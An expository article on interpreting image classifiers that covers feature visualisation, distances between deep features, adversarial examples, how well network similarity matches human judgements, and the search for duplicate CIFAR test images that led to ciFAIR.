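# Feature visualisation and deep-feature similarity as tools for interpreting image networks

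## Layers, units and distances in an image classifier

Feature visualisation and deep-feature similarity are techniques for studying what an artificial neural network has learned about images. Researchers apply them mostly to image classifiers, programs that take a photograph and return a label such as "golden retriever" or "container ship". These classifiers learn from labelled examples rather than hand-written rules, and what they learn is spread over millions of numerical weights that mean little to a person reading them. Deep-feature similarity starts from one image and retrieves others for which the network computes nearly the same internal values. Feature visualisation produces a synthetic image that makes a chosen part of the network respond strongly. People use both to describe what some part of a network "encodes", and their conclusions depend heavily on what they mean by that word.

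### From pixels to class scores

A digital colour image has a red, a green and a blue value at each pixel, so an image 224 pixels wide and 224 pixels high consists of 224 × 224 × 3 = 150,528 numbers. Listed in a fixed order, these numbers form a vector x, which is a point in a space of 150,528 dimensions.

The network is a chain of layers, each of which computes new numbers from the output of the previous one. Most layers in a convolutional network hold a set of filters, which are small blocks of weights. A filter slides across its input, and at each position it multiplies the numbers beneath it by its weights and adds up the products. The textbook chapter *Multiple Input and Multiple Output Channels*, from Dive into Deep Learning, gives a small example with two input planes (a colour photograph has three). The filter covers the values 1, 2, 4, 5 in one plane and 0, 1, 3, 4 in the other.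 Its weights are 1, 2, 3, 4 and 0, 1, 2, 3, so the output is 37 + 19 = 56. One step to the right, the same weights give 72. The network then usually sets any negative result to zero.

The result at one position is the activation of one neuron, and the whole grid of results from one filter is a channel. A unit is one output of a layer, either a single neuron or a channel. A filter uses the same weights at every position, so a channel that responds to vertical edges does so anywhere in the picture. According to the same chapter, training makes the channels useful jointly, so a visual property such as an edge may correspond to a direction, meaning a weighted combination of several channels, rather than to a single channel.

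In GoogLeNet, the network that Szegedy, Liu and colleagues (2014) described in *Going deeper with convolutions*, the grids shrink and the number of channels grows with depth. The input is 224 × 224 pixels, each with 3 colour values. After the first convolution there are 64 channels, each a grid of 112 × 112. Well into the network there are 832 channels of 14 × 14, and the last convolutional stage has 1,024 channels of 7 × 7. The network then averages each 7 × 7 grid down to one number, which leaves a vector of 1,024 activations and discards where on the grid each response occurred. ResNet-50, one of the networks that He, Zhang and colleagues (2015) introduced in *Deep Residual Learning for Image Recognition*, ends in the same way but with 2,048 channels.

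That final vector is the output of the penultimate layer. Engstrom, Tsipras and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Robustness as a Prior for Learned Representations*, follow the usual convention and call it the representation of the image, R(x). All that remains after it is a linear classifier. For each class c the network stores a vector of weights w_c and a constant b_c, and computes a score

z_c = w_c · R(x) + b_c.

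These scores are the logits. Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert (2017), in *Feature Visualization*, suggest reading them as the evidence for each class. The softmax function turns the logits into probabilities by raising e to the power of each one and dividing each result by the sum over all classes. With three classes and logits of 4, 2 and 1, the probabilities are 0.844, 0.114 and 0.042. Logits of 3, 1 and 0 give the same probabilities, because only the differences between logits matter. A class can therefore gain probability without gaining evidence. If the first logit stays at 4 and the other two drop to 0, the first class's probability rises to 0.965.

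### Distances between representations

If R(x) is a vector, the distance between two images can be measured as the distance between their vectors. The Euclidean distance is the straight-line distance, which is the square root of the sum of the squared differences between the vectors' components. The cosine distance is 1 minus the cosine of the angle between the vectors, where the cosine is their dot product divided by the product of their lengths. Cosine distance depends only on the angle, whereas Euclidean distance also depends on the vectors' lengths.

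The two measures can give different nearest images. Suppose the penultimate layer had only two units and the query image had the representation (3, 4).

| Image | Representation | Euclidean distance to query | Cosine with query | Squared Euclidean distance after scaling to length one |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | (6, 8) | 5.00 | 1.00 | 0.00 |
| B | (4, 3) | 1.41 | 0.96 | 0.08 |
| C | (5, 0) | 4.47 | 0.60 | 0.80 |

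By Euclidean distance the nearest neighbour is B, and A comes last. By cosine A comes first, since it points in exactly the same direction as the query and is merely twice as long. Now divide every vector by its own length. The query becomes (0.6, 0.8), A becomes the same point, B becomes (0.8, 0.6) and C becomes (1, 0). The Euclidean order is now A, B, C, the same as the cosine order. This always happens. For any two vectors u and v,

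‖u − v‖² = ‖u‖² + ‖v‖² − 2 u · v,

and when both have length one the right-hand side is 2 − 2 cos(u, v). A larger cosine then means a smaller distance, without exception, so the two measures rank neighbours identically. (For B, 2 − 2 × 0.96 = 0.08.)

Scaling R(x) to unit length discards its original length, which affects the classifier's output. Doubling R(x) doubles the gaps between the logits, apart from the constants b_c, and so makes the probabilities more extreme. The classifier would favour the same classes for image A as for the query, but with more confidence, even though the cosine distance between the two is zero.

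Researchers have looked up neighbours in this way since the first modern image classifiers. *ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks* (2012) presented AlexNet, a network trained on 1.2 million photographs in 1,000 categories from the ImageNet collection. For each of five test images, the paper showed the six training images closest to it by Euclidean distance in the last hidden layer, which has 4,096 units. The retrieved dogs and elephants appeared in various poses, and their pixels were generally not close to those of the query image. Five queries are too few to measure how reliably this happens, but they showed that distance in R(x) groups images by something other than raw colour values.

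### Gradients on pixels, and adversarial examples

Training uses gradient descent. The gradient lists, for each weight, the rate at which the error would change if that weight changed slightly. Training repeatedly adjusts all the weights by a small amount in the direction that lowers the error, while the images stay fixed.

Nothing in the mathematics requires it to be that way round. Each step from pixels to logits is differentiable (the kink at zero causes no trouble in practice), so one can hold the weights fixed and take the gradient with respect to the pixels. For a single linear unit with activation w · x the two cases mirror each other: the gradient with respect to the weights is the image x, and the gradient with respect to the image is w. In a deep network the standard algorithm, backpropagation, delivers either. Given some quantity g that depends on the image, the update is

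x ← x + η ∇g(x),

where η is a small step size and ∇g(x) the gradient on the pixels. If g is the activation of a unit, repeating the update is activation maximisation, the usual engine of feature visualisation. If g is minus the distance between R(x) and the representation of some target image, the procedure is representation inversion. The update climbs towards any image that raises g, including images that no camera would ever produce.

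A third choice of g, the network's error on the correct label, leads to adversarial examples, which Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) named in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*. They searched for the smallest change that would make a classifier return a chosen wrong label, and got AlexNet to label a series of ordinary photographs "ostrich". The average change was about 0.0065 on a scale where pixel values run from 0 to 1, less than two of the 255 steps in a normal image file. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, offered an explanation that needs only a linear unit. If each of n pixel values changes by a tiny amount ε, with a sign that matches the weight on that value, and the weights have average size m, the activation grows by εmn. With ε = 0.007, the value they used against GoogLeNet, the activation of a unit connected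 to all 150,528 values would grow by about 1,050 times the size of an average weight. Changes of the same size with random signs would largely cancel, and with equal weights would typically move the activation by about 3 times the size of a weight. Goodfellow and colleagues also noted a problem for similarity search. Many people in computer vision already used Euclidean distance between deep features to approximate perceived difference, but the two don't match if images nobody can tell apart fall into different classes.

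Small changes to an image can still fool classifiers. The main defence is adversarial training, which trains the network on the worst small change to each image. *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* (Reznik, Sipper and colleagues, 2026) lists four of the stronger ImageNet classifiers trained this way. These classifiers label 71 to 80 per cent of unaltered images correctly, but only 42 to 62 per cent when an attacker may shift each pixel value by up to 4 parts in 255. Adversarial training also lowers accuracy on unaltered images, by an average of 8.5 percentage points across the 30 such models that Bunzel (2026) compared with undefended networks in *VanillaBench*. Nor does it make networks categorise images as people do. Reznik and colleagues generated images that pairs of robust classifiers labelled differently, then asked people to choose between the two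 labels. Seventeen other robust classifiers agreed with a participant 67 per cent of the time on average, while participants agreed with each other 81 per cent of the time. Images designed to provoke disagreement will exaggerate the gap, but people did mostly agree on an answer where the classifiers missed it.

### Three meanings of "encodes"

"This layer encodes texture" may mean that one could recover the texture from the layer's activations. Researchers usually test this with a probe, a small classifier trained to predict the property from the activations. How much a probe recovers depends on the probe as well as on the layer. A layer cannot contain more information about the image than the layer before it, but Alain and Bengio (2016), in *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*, found that linear probes predicted the class label better from deeper layers. The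 label had become easier to extract with depth, while other information had been lost. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (2026) therefore distinguishes whether information is present, whether a linear decoder can extract it, and how complex a decoder must be to extract it.

Spiridonov, Rahmansetayesh and Baldi (2026), in *Layer-wise Input Recoverability in Deep Neural Networks*, studied nine ImageNet networks and tried to reconstruct each convolutional layer's input from its output with a linear decoder. In seven of them, including GoogLeNet and ResNet-50, the recoverable share of the variance fell from nearly all in the first layer to between 10 and 40 per cent in the last, counting only filters wider than one position. These figures are lower bounds, since larger decoders recovered more. The researchers also replaced each layer's trained weights with random ones in 13 networks,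 four of them trained on smaller image sets. In 10 of the 13, the random weights preserved slightly more information on average, so recoverable information is not necessarily a result of training.

A different claim is that the network uses the information, so that altering it changes the output. In *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence* (2025), the philosopher David Chalmers identifies probing's reliance on information rather than use as a general problem, and *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) notes that activations can contain leftovers from earlier processing that no later step uses. The last step of ResNet-50 can ignore information in this way. Its linear classifier maps 2,048 activations to 1,000 logits, so it must send at least 1,048 independent directions to zero. A probe could detect a difference between two representations along any of those directions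 even though every class score was the same. Establishing use requires changing the activations and measuring the effect downstream.

The word can also refer to the inputs that make a unit respond. In this sense, a "dog-face unit" is one that activates strongly for dog faces. This describes how the unit responds to images, but not how later layers use its output. The response may not be particular to that unit, either. Szegedy, Zaremba and their co-authors found that the real images that most activated single units of AlexNet looked coherent, but so did those that most activated random directions in the same layer.

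Deep-feature similarity helps show what information can be recovered from a layer. If two different photographs have almost the same R(x), a simple decoder cannot tell them apart, and the layer has suppressed whatever distinguishes them. In the penultimate layer, similarity also limits how differently the classifier can use two representations, since the difference between two images' scores for class c is at most the length of w_c times their representation distance. Very close neighbours must therefore get similar scores, but distant images may too, because Euclidean distance includes directions that the classifier ignores.

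Feature visualisation concerns the inputs that make a unit respond and does not test how the network uses that response. For a unit in the penultimate layer, this use is easy to work out, because the unit's contribution to a class score is its activation times a single weight. Units in earlier layers have no single weight linking them to a class score, so finding out what depends on them requires intervening on their activations.

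## Human judgements of similarity as a test of deep features

Two images that lie very close together in a network's penultimate layer must get similar class scores, but they may not look alike to a person. To test whether they do, researchers show people a few images, ask them to choose which are most alike, and count how often the network's distances lead to the same choice.

### Choices between distorted patches

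Zhang, Isola and colleagues (2018), in *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Deep Features as a Perceptual Metric*, gathered 484,000 such choices from online workers. For each choice, a worker saw two altered versions of a 64 × 64 pixel image patch and picked the one closer to the original, which took about three seconds. Most of the choices involved artificial alterations: noise, blur, colour shifts, compression, small warps, and the errors of 96 small networks that the researchers had trained briefly on tasks such as removing noise. The other 134,500 choices involved the output of real programs that enlarge, deblur or colourise pictures, or fill in missing video frames. The researchers used small patches partly so that workers would focus on visual detail rather than on what the picture showed.

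A worker might still decide to attend to colour and ignore sharpness, or the reverse. The researchers therefore ran a second test, in which every question had a correct answer. People saw a patch for one second and then, after a quarter of a second, either the same patch or a distorted one, and had to say whether the two were the same. A good distance should be smallest for the pairs that people mistake for identical. Across the methods compared, scores on the two tests had a correlation of 0.93, so the forced choices reflect more than each worker's private criterion. (These 28,800 same-or-different judgements are extra to the 484,000.)

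To get a distance out of a network, Zhang and colleagues fed it both patches and compared the activations at several layers:

d(x, x₀) = Σ_l 1/(H_l W_l) Σ_{h,w} ‖ w_l ⊙ (ŷ^l_{hw} − ŷ₀^l_{hw}) ‖².

Layer l is a grid of H_l × W_l positions. At each position, the activations of all the channels form a vector, and ŷ is that vector scaled to length one. The formula subtracts one patch's vector from the other's and multiplies each channel's difference by a weight from w_l (⊙ means entry-by-entry multiplication). It then squares the results, adds them up, averages over positions and sums over layers. When every weight is 1, the formula gives twice the cosine distance at each position. The researchers also fitted the weights to the human choices and called the result Learned Perceptual Image Patch Similarity, or LPIPS. For AlexNet, they fitted only 1,152 weights, one per channel, and left the network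 itself unchanged.

A method's score is the average percentage of human judgements that match its choice. If four out of five people picked the left patch, a method that also picks it scores 80 for that comparison. Random guessing scores 50 on average.

| Method | Artificial distortions | Output of real programs | All six test sets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Euclidean distance between pixels | 68.9 | 60.3 | 63.2 |
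| SSIM | 69.7 | 59.8 | 63.1 |
| FSIM | 70.0 | 60.6 | 63.8 |
| Network with random weights | 70.6 | 61.1 | 64.3 |
| BiGAN, trained without labels | 76.4 | 64.4 | 68.4 |
| VGG | 75.7 | 62.6 | 67.0 |
| AlexNet | 76.8 | 65.0 | 68.9 |
| AlexNet with fitted channel weights | 78.7 | 65.3 | 69.8 |
| AlexNet retrained throughout on the judgements | 80.6 | 64.3 | 69.7 |
| People | 82.6 | 69.5 | 73.9 |

SSIM and FSIM are hand-designed formulas that compare local structure. The network with random weights barely beats them, so most of AlexNet's lead comes from training rather than the arrangement of its layers. The training doesn't need labels, since BiGAN, which learned to generate images, comes within half a point of AlexNet. Retraining all of AlexNet's layers on the human choices improved its results on the kinds of distortion in its training data, but made them slightly worse on the output of real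 programs.

Deep features' lead over the older formulas depends partly on the choice of distortions. SSIM was not designed for shifted or warped images, and Zhang and colleagues included many of those. On an older collection, TID2013, AlexNet did only about as well as FSIM. Zhang and colleagues thought the geometric distortions were the likely reason for the difference.

The figure of 73.9 for people is too high, because the calculation behind it can compare a worker's vote with itself. If a fraction p of workers chose one patch, Zhang and colleagues credited a typical person with p² + (1 − p)², which is 0.68 for a split of four to one. But of the ten possible pairs of different workers in that split, only six agree, which gives 0.6. With five votes on every question, the same correction lowers 73.9 to (5 × 73.9 − 100) / 4, or about 67.4. AlexNet's distances therefore predicted one worker's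 choice slightly better than another worker's choice did. This is a modest result, because individual votes are noisy and a method that always matched the majority would score higher than either.

None of these scores is for the penultimate layer. AlexNet's distance sums differences over five convolutional layers and leaves out the 4,096-unit layer before the classifier. It also compares the patches position by position, whereas GoogLeNet and ResNet-50 average over positions before R(x). The fitted weights are some evidence that depth helps, since 80 per cent of the channels in AlexNet's first layer got a weight of zero, compared with 28 per cent in the fifth. But using these results to support nearest neighbours in R(x) extends them to a different layer and, usually, to a different kind of similarity.

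The second extension is riskier, because a good score on patches is a poor guide to how a distance will do on whole images. In *The Many Senses of Visual Similarity*, Wang, Nitzan and colleagues (2026) scored several distances both on Zhang's patches and on NIGHTS, a set of human judgements about whole generated images. LPIPS and a newer metric, DreamSim, scored almost the same on the patches (68.4 and 68.3), but on NIGHTS LPIPS scored 76.4 and DreamSim 96.2. DreamSim had the advantage of being trained on judgements of that kind. But Qwen3-VL-Embedding, a large model that turns images and text into vectors, also beat LPIPS on NIGHTS, scoring 87.9 without any tuning by Wang and colleagues, even though it scored only 65.2 on the patches.

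### Whole photographs and the penultimate layer

In *Transforming Neural Network Visual Representations to Predict Human Judgments of Similarity*, Attarian, Roads and Mozer (2020) tested the penultimate layer on photographs of birds from 16 species in four families. They used 112,784 human judgements of which of two reference birds was more like a query bird. For each photograph, they took R(x) from the 4,096-unit penultimate layer of VGG16, a classifier, and predicted that people would choose the reference whose R(x) had the larger dot product with the query's. This was right 67.8 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for guessing.

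They then put a matrix W between the two vectors, so that the similarity of a query q and a reference r became

s(q, r) = R(q)ᵀ W R(r),

and fitted W to the human choices. An earlier method that only rescales each unit separately reached 78.0 per cent on the same data. Letting W mix the units freely raised the figure to 90.3 per cent.

The 90.3 per cent is the accuracy of a fitted decoder, and it is easy to read too much into it. A full W has nearly 17 million entries, about 185 for every comparison in the training data, and the test comparisons reused the same photographs in new combinations. Accuracy dropped on photographs not used in the fitting, although the more flexible versions of W still did better than the simpler ones. The best W was also asymmetric, so the similarity of A to B could differ from that of B to A. Psychologists have long known that human judgements behave like this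 (people may find North Korea more like China than China like North Korea), but a distance is always symmetric. The result is good evidence that much of the information behind people's choices can be extracted linearly from R(x), but for someone who simply looks up neighbours in R(x), the relevant figure is closer to 67.8 per cent.

A much broader test used the odd-one-out task, in which a person sees three pictures and picks the one least like the others. *Human Alignment of Neural Network Representations* (Muttenthaler, Dippel and colleagues, 2022) used 1.46 million such responses to photographs of 1,854 kinds of object. Some triplets are easy, such as a cat, a dog and a candelabra. Others have no obvious answer, and people disagree about them, so no method could match more than about 67.2 per cent of the responses, while guessing would match a third. For a network, the researchers computed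 the cosine similarity of each pair and counted the picture outside the most similar pair as the odd one out.

The test covered both the penultimate layer, R(x), and the logits. In networks trained with the standard classification loss, the logits consistently matched human judgements better. The logits cannot contain any information that R(x) lacks, so a plausible explanation is that they match better because they contain less. Distance in R(x) also counts differences that the classifier ignores, and discarding those differences helps if people ignore them too.

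Results after fitting support the view that the penultimate layer holds more useful information than the logits, but that its raw distances give weight to things people disregard. When Muttenthaler and colleagues learned a linear transform from the human responses and tested it on objects not used in the fitting, the penultimate layer nearly always did better than the logits. For one ResNet-50, the better of the two layers scored 51.0 per cent without the transform, and the penultimate layer scored 56.1 per cent with it. The penultimate layer was also the better starting point for training classifiers on 12 other image collections.

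Some of the remaining errors are hard to explain by human disagreement. Networks trained on ImageNet were still wrong on 10 to 30 per cent of the triplets where people were most consistent. Models such as CLIP, which are trained to match images with captions, made almost no errors on them. Across all the triplets, these image-and-text models reached 60 to 61.5 per cent accuracy after the linear transform. The results differed little even though the training sets ranged from 400 million to 6.6 billion images, so Muttenthaler and colleagues doubted that more data of the same kind would close the gap.

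These are averages over ordinary photographs, so they do not rule out deliberately constructed exceptions. For example, Engstrom and colleagues' comparison of standard and adversarially trained networks includes images that look different but have matching representations.

### Accuracy is a poor guide to agreement

Kumar, Houlsby and colleagues (2022), in *Do better ImageNet classifiers assess perceptual similarity better?*, found that with standard training settings, more accurate classifiers matched human judgements on Zhang's patches less well. They trained each design five times on ImageNet pictures shrunk to 64 × 64 pixels, because networks trained on larger pictures classify small ones badly, and then computed the patch distance from several layers with all weights equal. ResNet-18 classified 52.0 per cent of images correctly and scored 68.5 on the patches, while EfficientNet-B5 classified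 66.3 per cent correctly and scored 67.2. AlexNet scored higher than all of them, at 68.9.

Kumar and colleagues then deliberately weakened the networks. A ResNet with only six layers scored 69.1, but with fewer layers both accuracy and agreement fell. They trained 722 networks, varying depth, width, length of training and other settings, and in most of these series agreement rose with accuracy up to a point and then declined. The classifiers that agreed best with people were right only 20 to 40 per cent of the time. Some shallow networks whose training ended early reached 70.2, as good as the best networks Zhang and colleagues had trained directly on human choices.

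The differences are small in absolute terms. ResNet-18 and EfficientNet-B5 are 1.3 points apart, but the range from an untrained network to AlexNet is only 4.6, so the loss is a fair part of what training gained. Kumar and colleagues could not find the cause. They considered whether the networks that matched people poorly were less sensitive to distortions or relied more on fine detail, but neither explained the difference.

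The evidence for an actual decline is weaker for whole photographs. In *The challenge of representation learning*, Günther, Marelli and Petilli (2023) compared 26 networks with similarity ratings for 3,000 pairs of ImageNet pictures and with four other sets of human data, including ratings of how typical a picture is of its category and the time people took to tell two pictures apart. They computed cosine similarity at every layer of every network. A late convolutional layer of GoogLeNet matched the similarity ratings best, with a rank correlation of 0.774, although GoogLeNet's accuracy is 66.3 per cent and the best classifier in the comparison reaches about 80 per cent. The penultimate layer of VGG-M-1024, a network with 62.2 per cent accuracy, reached 0.741 and had the best average rank over the three sets of ratings. This is about the most direct support for using a penultimate layer in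 this literature. Correlations with response times were much weaker, at no more than about 0.23 for any layer.

Overall, networks of middling accuracy tended to match human judgements of similarity best. But Günther and colleagues judged each network by its single best layer, and the networks differed in much besides accuracy. The researchers speculated that the most accurate networks did not do best because of training on very fine categories. The usual measure of accuracy treats mistaking a spotted salamander for a fire salamander as just as wrong as mistaking it for a toaster, so a network may learn to give small details as much weight as overall form.

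On the odd-one-out task, Muttenthaler and colleagues found a correlation of only 0.099 between ImageNet accuracy and agreement with people. AlexNet matched 50.5 per cent of human responses, and NASNet-Large, which is 24 percentage points more accurate on ImageNet, matched 51.7 per cent. The triplet format does not explain the weak correlation, because more accurate classifiers did better on similar triplets built from category labels instead of human choices, with a correlation of 0.70. For whole photographs, it is safest to say that accuracy predicts very little about agreement with people. The finding that better classifiers match human judgements less well is firm only for small distorted patches.

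The training objective, the quantity a network is trained to improve, makes more difference. Muttenthaler and colleagues compared versions of ResNet-50 with the same architecture and nearly the same accuracy. One computed its class scores from the angles between vectors and matched 52.8 per cent of human choices. Another was trained on slightly softened labels, a common way to reduce overconfidence, and matched 45.8 per cent.

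Chang Ortega, Le Lan and colleagues (2026), in *Not Too Generative, Not Too Discriminative*, varied the objective on its own. Ordinary classifiers learn discriminatively: training improves only p(y | x), the probability of the right label y given the image x. Generative training improves p(x), the probability that the model assigns to the image itself. Because

log p(x, y) = log p(y | x) + log p(x),

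a single network can learn from both terms, and the researchers set the balance with a number α that runs from 0 (purely discriminative) to 1 (purely generative). They trained 11 networks along this range with the same architecture and data. On Zhang's patches the best was α = 0.6. It had the highest score on the forced choices, and on the same-or-different test it got 57.5 against 58.4 for the best ordinary classifier.

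The best value of α lay between 0.3 and 0.8 in all five other comparisons with people, which included judgements of how glossy a surface looks and the spread of labels people give to ambiguous pictures. With the architecture held constant, the purely discriminative network matched human perception of gloss better than the purely generative one, and a mixture did better than both, although an earlier study had credited generative training with a more human perception of gloss. The ImageNet experiments, including the patch test, are the weakest part of the work because, to save computation, their networks learned from another network's compressed codes instead of from pixels. The best mixture also differs from task to task, so no single setting is the most human-like.

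### Similar in what respect?

Zhang and colleagues themselves ask whether a red circle is more like a red square or a blue circle. The answer depends on whether colour or shape matters, and psychologists have made the same objection to the idea of overall similarity for decades. Someone looking for near-copies, such as duplicate test images in CIFAR, needs images that match in almost every detail, while someone looking for other dogs in the same pose needs to ignore breed and background.

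A distance in R(x) combines all these respects in fixed proportions, which the network learns by training to classify images. If the nearest neighbours of a sitting spaniel are all sitting spaniels on grass, then pose, breed or background could explain the list equally well, so a researcher can't conclude from it that the layer encodes pose. Separating these explanations requires images that vary in one respect while the others stay the same.

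Wang and colleagues generated 24,342 triplets of pictures that differed in several ways at once, and asked people to pick the odd one out with respect to a named aspect, such as the lighting, the animal's pose or the background. The answers often changed with the aspect. LPIPS and DreamSim cannot take the aspect into account, so they choose the same picture from a triplet whichever aspect is named. LPIPS matched 46.2 per cent of the votes and DreamSim matched 50.5 per cent, where guessing would match a third.

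Vision-language models accept text along with images, so users can tell them which aspect to compare. Wang and colleagues had such models rate the similarity of each pair from 0 to 10. GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, both since replaced by newer models, matched 55.5 and 58.4 per cent of the votes respectively. Gemini rose to 62.0 per cent when given all three pictures together, as the human annotators were. A smaller model that the researchers trained on the votes reached 64.7 per cent with only two pictures at a time.

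They put agreement among people at 67.5 per cent, but their calculation, like Zhang's, can compare a person's vote with itself. With a little under five votes per question, two different annotators would agree only about 59 per cent of the time. Before any training on the votes, Gemini therefore predicted an annotator's answer about as well as another annotator would. Training on the votes added six points, so Gemini had still missed some of what people agree on.

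Models did less well on the output of 17 image-editing and 3D programs not used in training. In this test, the choice was between two pictures, and the trained model matched 79.3 per cent of the votes, compared with about 89 per cent for humans. Double-counted votes cannot explain a gap that wide. Telling the model which aspect to compare also did not fully isolate that aspect. When Wang and colleagues asked the trained model to compare only the number of objects, it rated a picture of two ducks as closer to another pair of ducks than to pairs of other things.

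Besides properties visible in a single picture, such as colour, pose and category, people notice when two pictures share only a structure. For example, a row of matches at successive stages of burning resembles a row of bananas at successive stages of ripening. In *Relational Visual Similarity*, Nguyen, Mo and colleagues (2025) trained a vision-language model to detect this kind of likeness. They captioned about 115,000 pictures, replacing specific objects with placeholders, as in "transformation of {subject} over time", and trained the model to place each picture near its caption. They then found the nearest neighbour of each of 1,000 query pictures in a collection of about 28,000, and had GPT-4o rate from 0 to 10 how well each pair shared an underlying logic.

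Neighbours chosen by LPIPS averaged 4.56, compared with 5.14 for DINO, a network trained on images without labels, 5.91 for CLIP and 6.77 for the new model. Training DINO and CLIP on the same captions improved their scores, but they remained below the new model's. Nguyen and colleagues concluded that relational likeness depends on knowledge of the world that a purely visual network lacks. A language model's ratings are a weak substitute for human ones, so they also asked people to compare the new model's neighbours with those of each rival. People could call the two equal, and they preferred the new model's neighbours in 42.5 to 60.7 per cent of cases, depending on the rival. The queries all came from pictures selected for having an interesting structure, so the test shows what the older distances miss when such a structure is present, but not how often it matters in an ordinary collection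 of photographs.

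## Finding duplicate test images in CIFAR

It is easier to find copies of an image using representation distance than to predict which pictures people will find alike. A copy only has to lie closer to the original than thousands of other images do, and a person can check each match by eye. Barz and Denzler (2019), in *Do we train on test data?*, used nearest neighbours in this way to find test images in CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 that also appear in the training sets.

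CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 are among the most heavily used datasets in image classification. Each has 50,000 training images and 10,000 test images of 32 × 32 pixels, in 10 broad classes for CIFAR-10 and 100 narrower ones for CIFAR-100. Both come from Tiny Images, a set of about 80 million pictures gathered automatically from search engines. If the web holds two versions of a photograph, such as the original and a recoloured crop, one can end up in the training set and the other in the test set. A network that has memorised the training version may then classify the test version correctly without having learned much about the class. Comparing files pixel by pixel does not catch such pairs. Leading networks in 2019 often differed by only one or two percentage points in accuracy, so a few hundred duplicates among 10,000 test images could affect how they compare.

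### From 500 million pairs to a few hundred

Barz and Denzler trained a small convolutional network to classify the training images. They then ran every training and test image through it and took the output of the global average pooling layer, the same averaging step that produces R(x) in GoogLeNet and ResNet-50. They scaled each vector to length one, so that Euclidean and cosine distance give the same ranking, and found each test image's nearest neighbour in the training set. This reduced the 500 million possible pairs in each collection to 10,000.

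An annotator then went through the pairs, starting with the closest. For each pair, the annotator saw both images, their distance and a map of their pixel differences, and chose one of four categories. In an exact duplicate, almost all the pixels match. Near-duplicates come from the same camera shot but differ by some later change, such as a shift, a rescaling or a different tint. "Very similar" pairs show different content, but the difference is only visible at a second glance. All other pairs are "different". Barz and Denzler count the first three categories as duplicates.

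Data augmentation makes the network's features suitable for finding near-duplicates. In this standard part of training, the network receives many randomly altered versions of each image, all with the same label. To classify them all correctly, it has to learn features that change little under those alterations. Near-duplicates differ from their originals in much the same ways, so both images get nearly the same vector even when most of their pixels differ. Augmentation also makes duplicates a bigger problem for testing, since a near-duplicate in the test set may look just like one of the altered images used in training.

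Barz and Denzler judged that counting every pair closer than a set threshold as a duplicate would find most of the duplicates but also produce many false matches. This is probably because the network learned to classify, which favours giving all images of a class similar features. Photographs of two different oranges on a white background can therefore be as close together as two versions of one photograph. Simpler measures have a similar problem. *Image recognition from raw labels collected without annotators* (2019) describes a search for copies of CIFAR test images using pixel distance and SSIM, the hand-designed formula for local structure. The researchers also had to check the candidates by eye, because some distant pairs were extremely similar and some close pairs were not.

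### Error rates with and without the duplicates

| | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|
| Duplicates between test and training set | 286 | 891 |
| Duplicates within the test set | 39 | 104 |
| ResNet-110 error on test images with a training duplicate | 0% | 2.9% |
| ResNet-110 error on the full test set | 5.3% | 26.1% |

According to the paper's abstract, 3.3 per cent of CIFAR-10 test images and 10 per cent of CIFAR-100 test images have duplicates in the training set, but those figures include duplicates within the test set. Without them, the shares are 2.9 and 8.9 per cent. Most of the pairs were near-duplicates, and CIFAR-10 had no exact duplicates. Barz and Denzler suggest that CIFAR-100 has more duplicates because its classes are narrower, and that it is easier to find 5,000 different pictures of birds than 500 of maple trees. The cockroach class, which has 100 test images, had 33 duplicates.

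At its usual error rate, ResNet-110 would have misclassified about 15 of the 286 CIFAR-10 images and 232 of the 891 CIFAR-100 images. It misclassified none of the CIFAR-10 images and about 26 of the CIFAR-100 images. Barz and Denzler attribute the difference to memorisation, which probably explains most of it. But pictures that circulate in several versions could also be unusually clear examples of their class. Separating the two effects would require retraining the network without the copies, which they did not do.

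Barz and Denzler replaced the duplicates in the test sets with new pictures from Tiny Images. They looked at each candidate next to its three nearest neighbours in the existing sets and rejected it if it duplicated any of them. The resulting datasets, ciFAIR-10 and ciFAIR-100, keep the original training sets, so networks already trained on CIFAR can be tested on them. Barz and Denzler trained six networks and measured their error rates, in per cent, on the old and new test sets.

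| Network | CIFAR-10 | ciFAIR-10 | CIFAR-100 | ciFAIR-100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain-11 | 5.91 | 6.43 | 27.82 | 31.34 |
| ResNet-110 | 5.26 | 5.77 | 26.05 | 29.24 |
| Wide ResNet | 3.89 | 4.25 | 18.95 | 21.48 |
| DenseNet | 3.90 | 4.20 | 18.62 | 21.02 |
| ResNeXt | 3.56 | 3.95 | 18.38 | 20.84 |
| PyramidNet | 3.58 | 4.00 | 17.05 | 19.38 |

The error rate rose by an average of 0.41 percentage points on CIFAR-10 and 2.73 on CIFAR-100. (The abstract's "drop in classification accuracy of between 9% and 14%" refers to the increase in errors relative to the original number.)

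Memorised duplicates cannot account for the whole increase in error. ResNet-110 made 526 errors on CIFAR-10, none of them on the 286 images with training duplicates, so its error rate on the other 9,714 was 5.4 per cent. If the replacements had been as hard as those 9,714 images, its error rate on ciFAIR-10 would have been about the same, but it was 5.77 per cent. The 51 extra errors must all have been on replaced images, so ResNet-110 got at least 16 per cent of the replacements wrong. For CIFAR-100, the same calculation gives an expected error rate of 28.3 per cent, but the measured rate was 29.24. Harder replacement images therefore explain roughly 70 per cent of ResNet-110's increase on CIFAR-10 and 30 per cent on CIFAR-100, even though Barz and Denzler had tried to keep the new images comparable.

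The ranking of the networks barely changed. It stayed the same on CIFAR-100, and on CIFAR-10 only Wide ResNet and DenseNet swapped places, after differing by a single test image. The duplicates therefore do not explain the newer networks' lead over the older ones. But all six networks were large enough to memorise the whole training set. Barz and Denzler point out that a smaller network might generalise just as well but fail to memorise the duplicates, so the original test would have underrated it. Such networks may have gone unpublished for that reason, and a comparison of six large ones cannot rule this out.

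### How many duplicates the search missed

A single annotator sorted the pairs. According to the contributions statement in the 2020 journal version of *Do We Train on Test Data?*, this was Barz, who also wrote the search software, chose the replacements and ran the experiments. Nobody labelled the pairs a second time, so it is unknown how often another person would have disagreed. This matters most for the "very similar" category.

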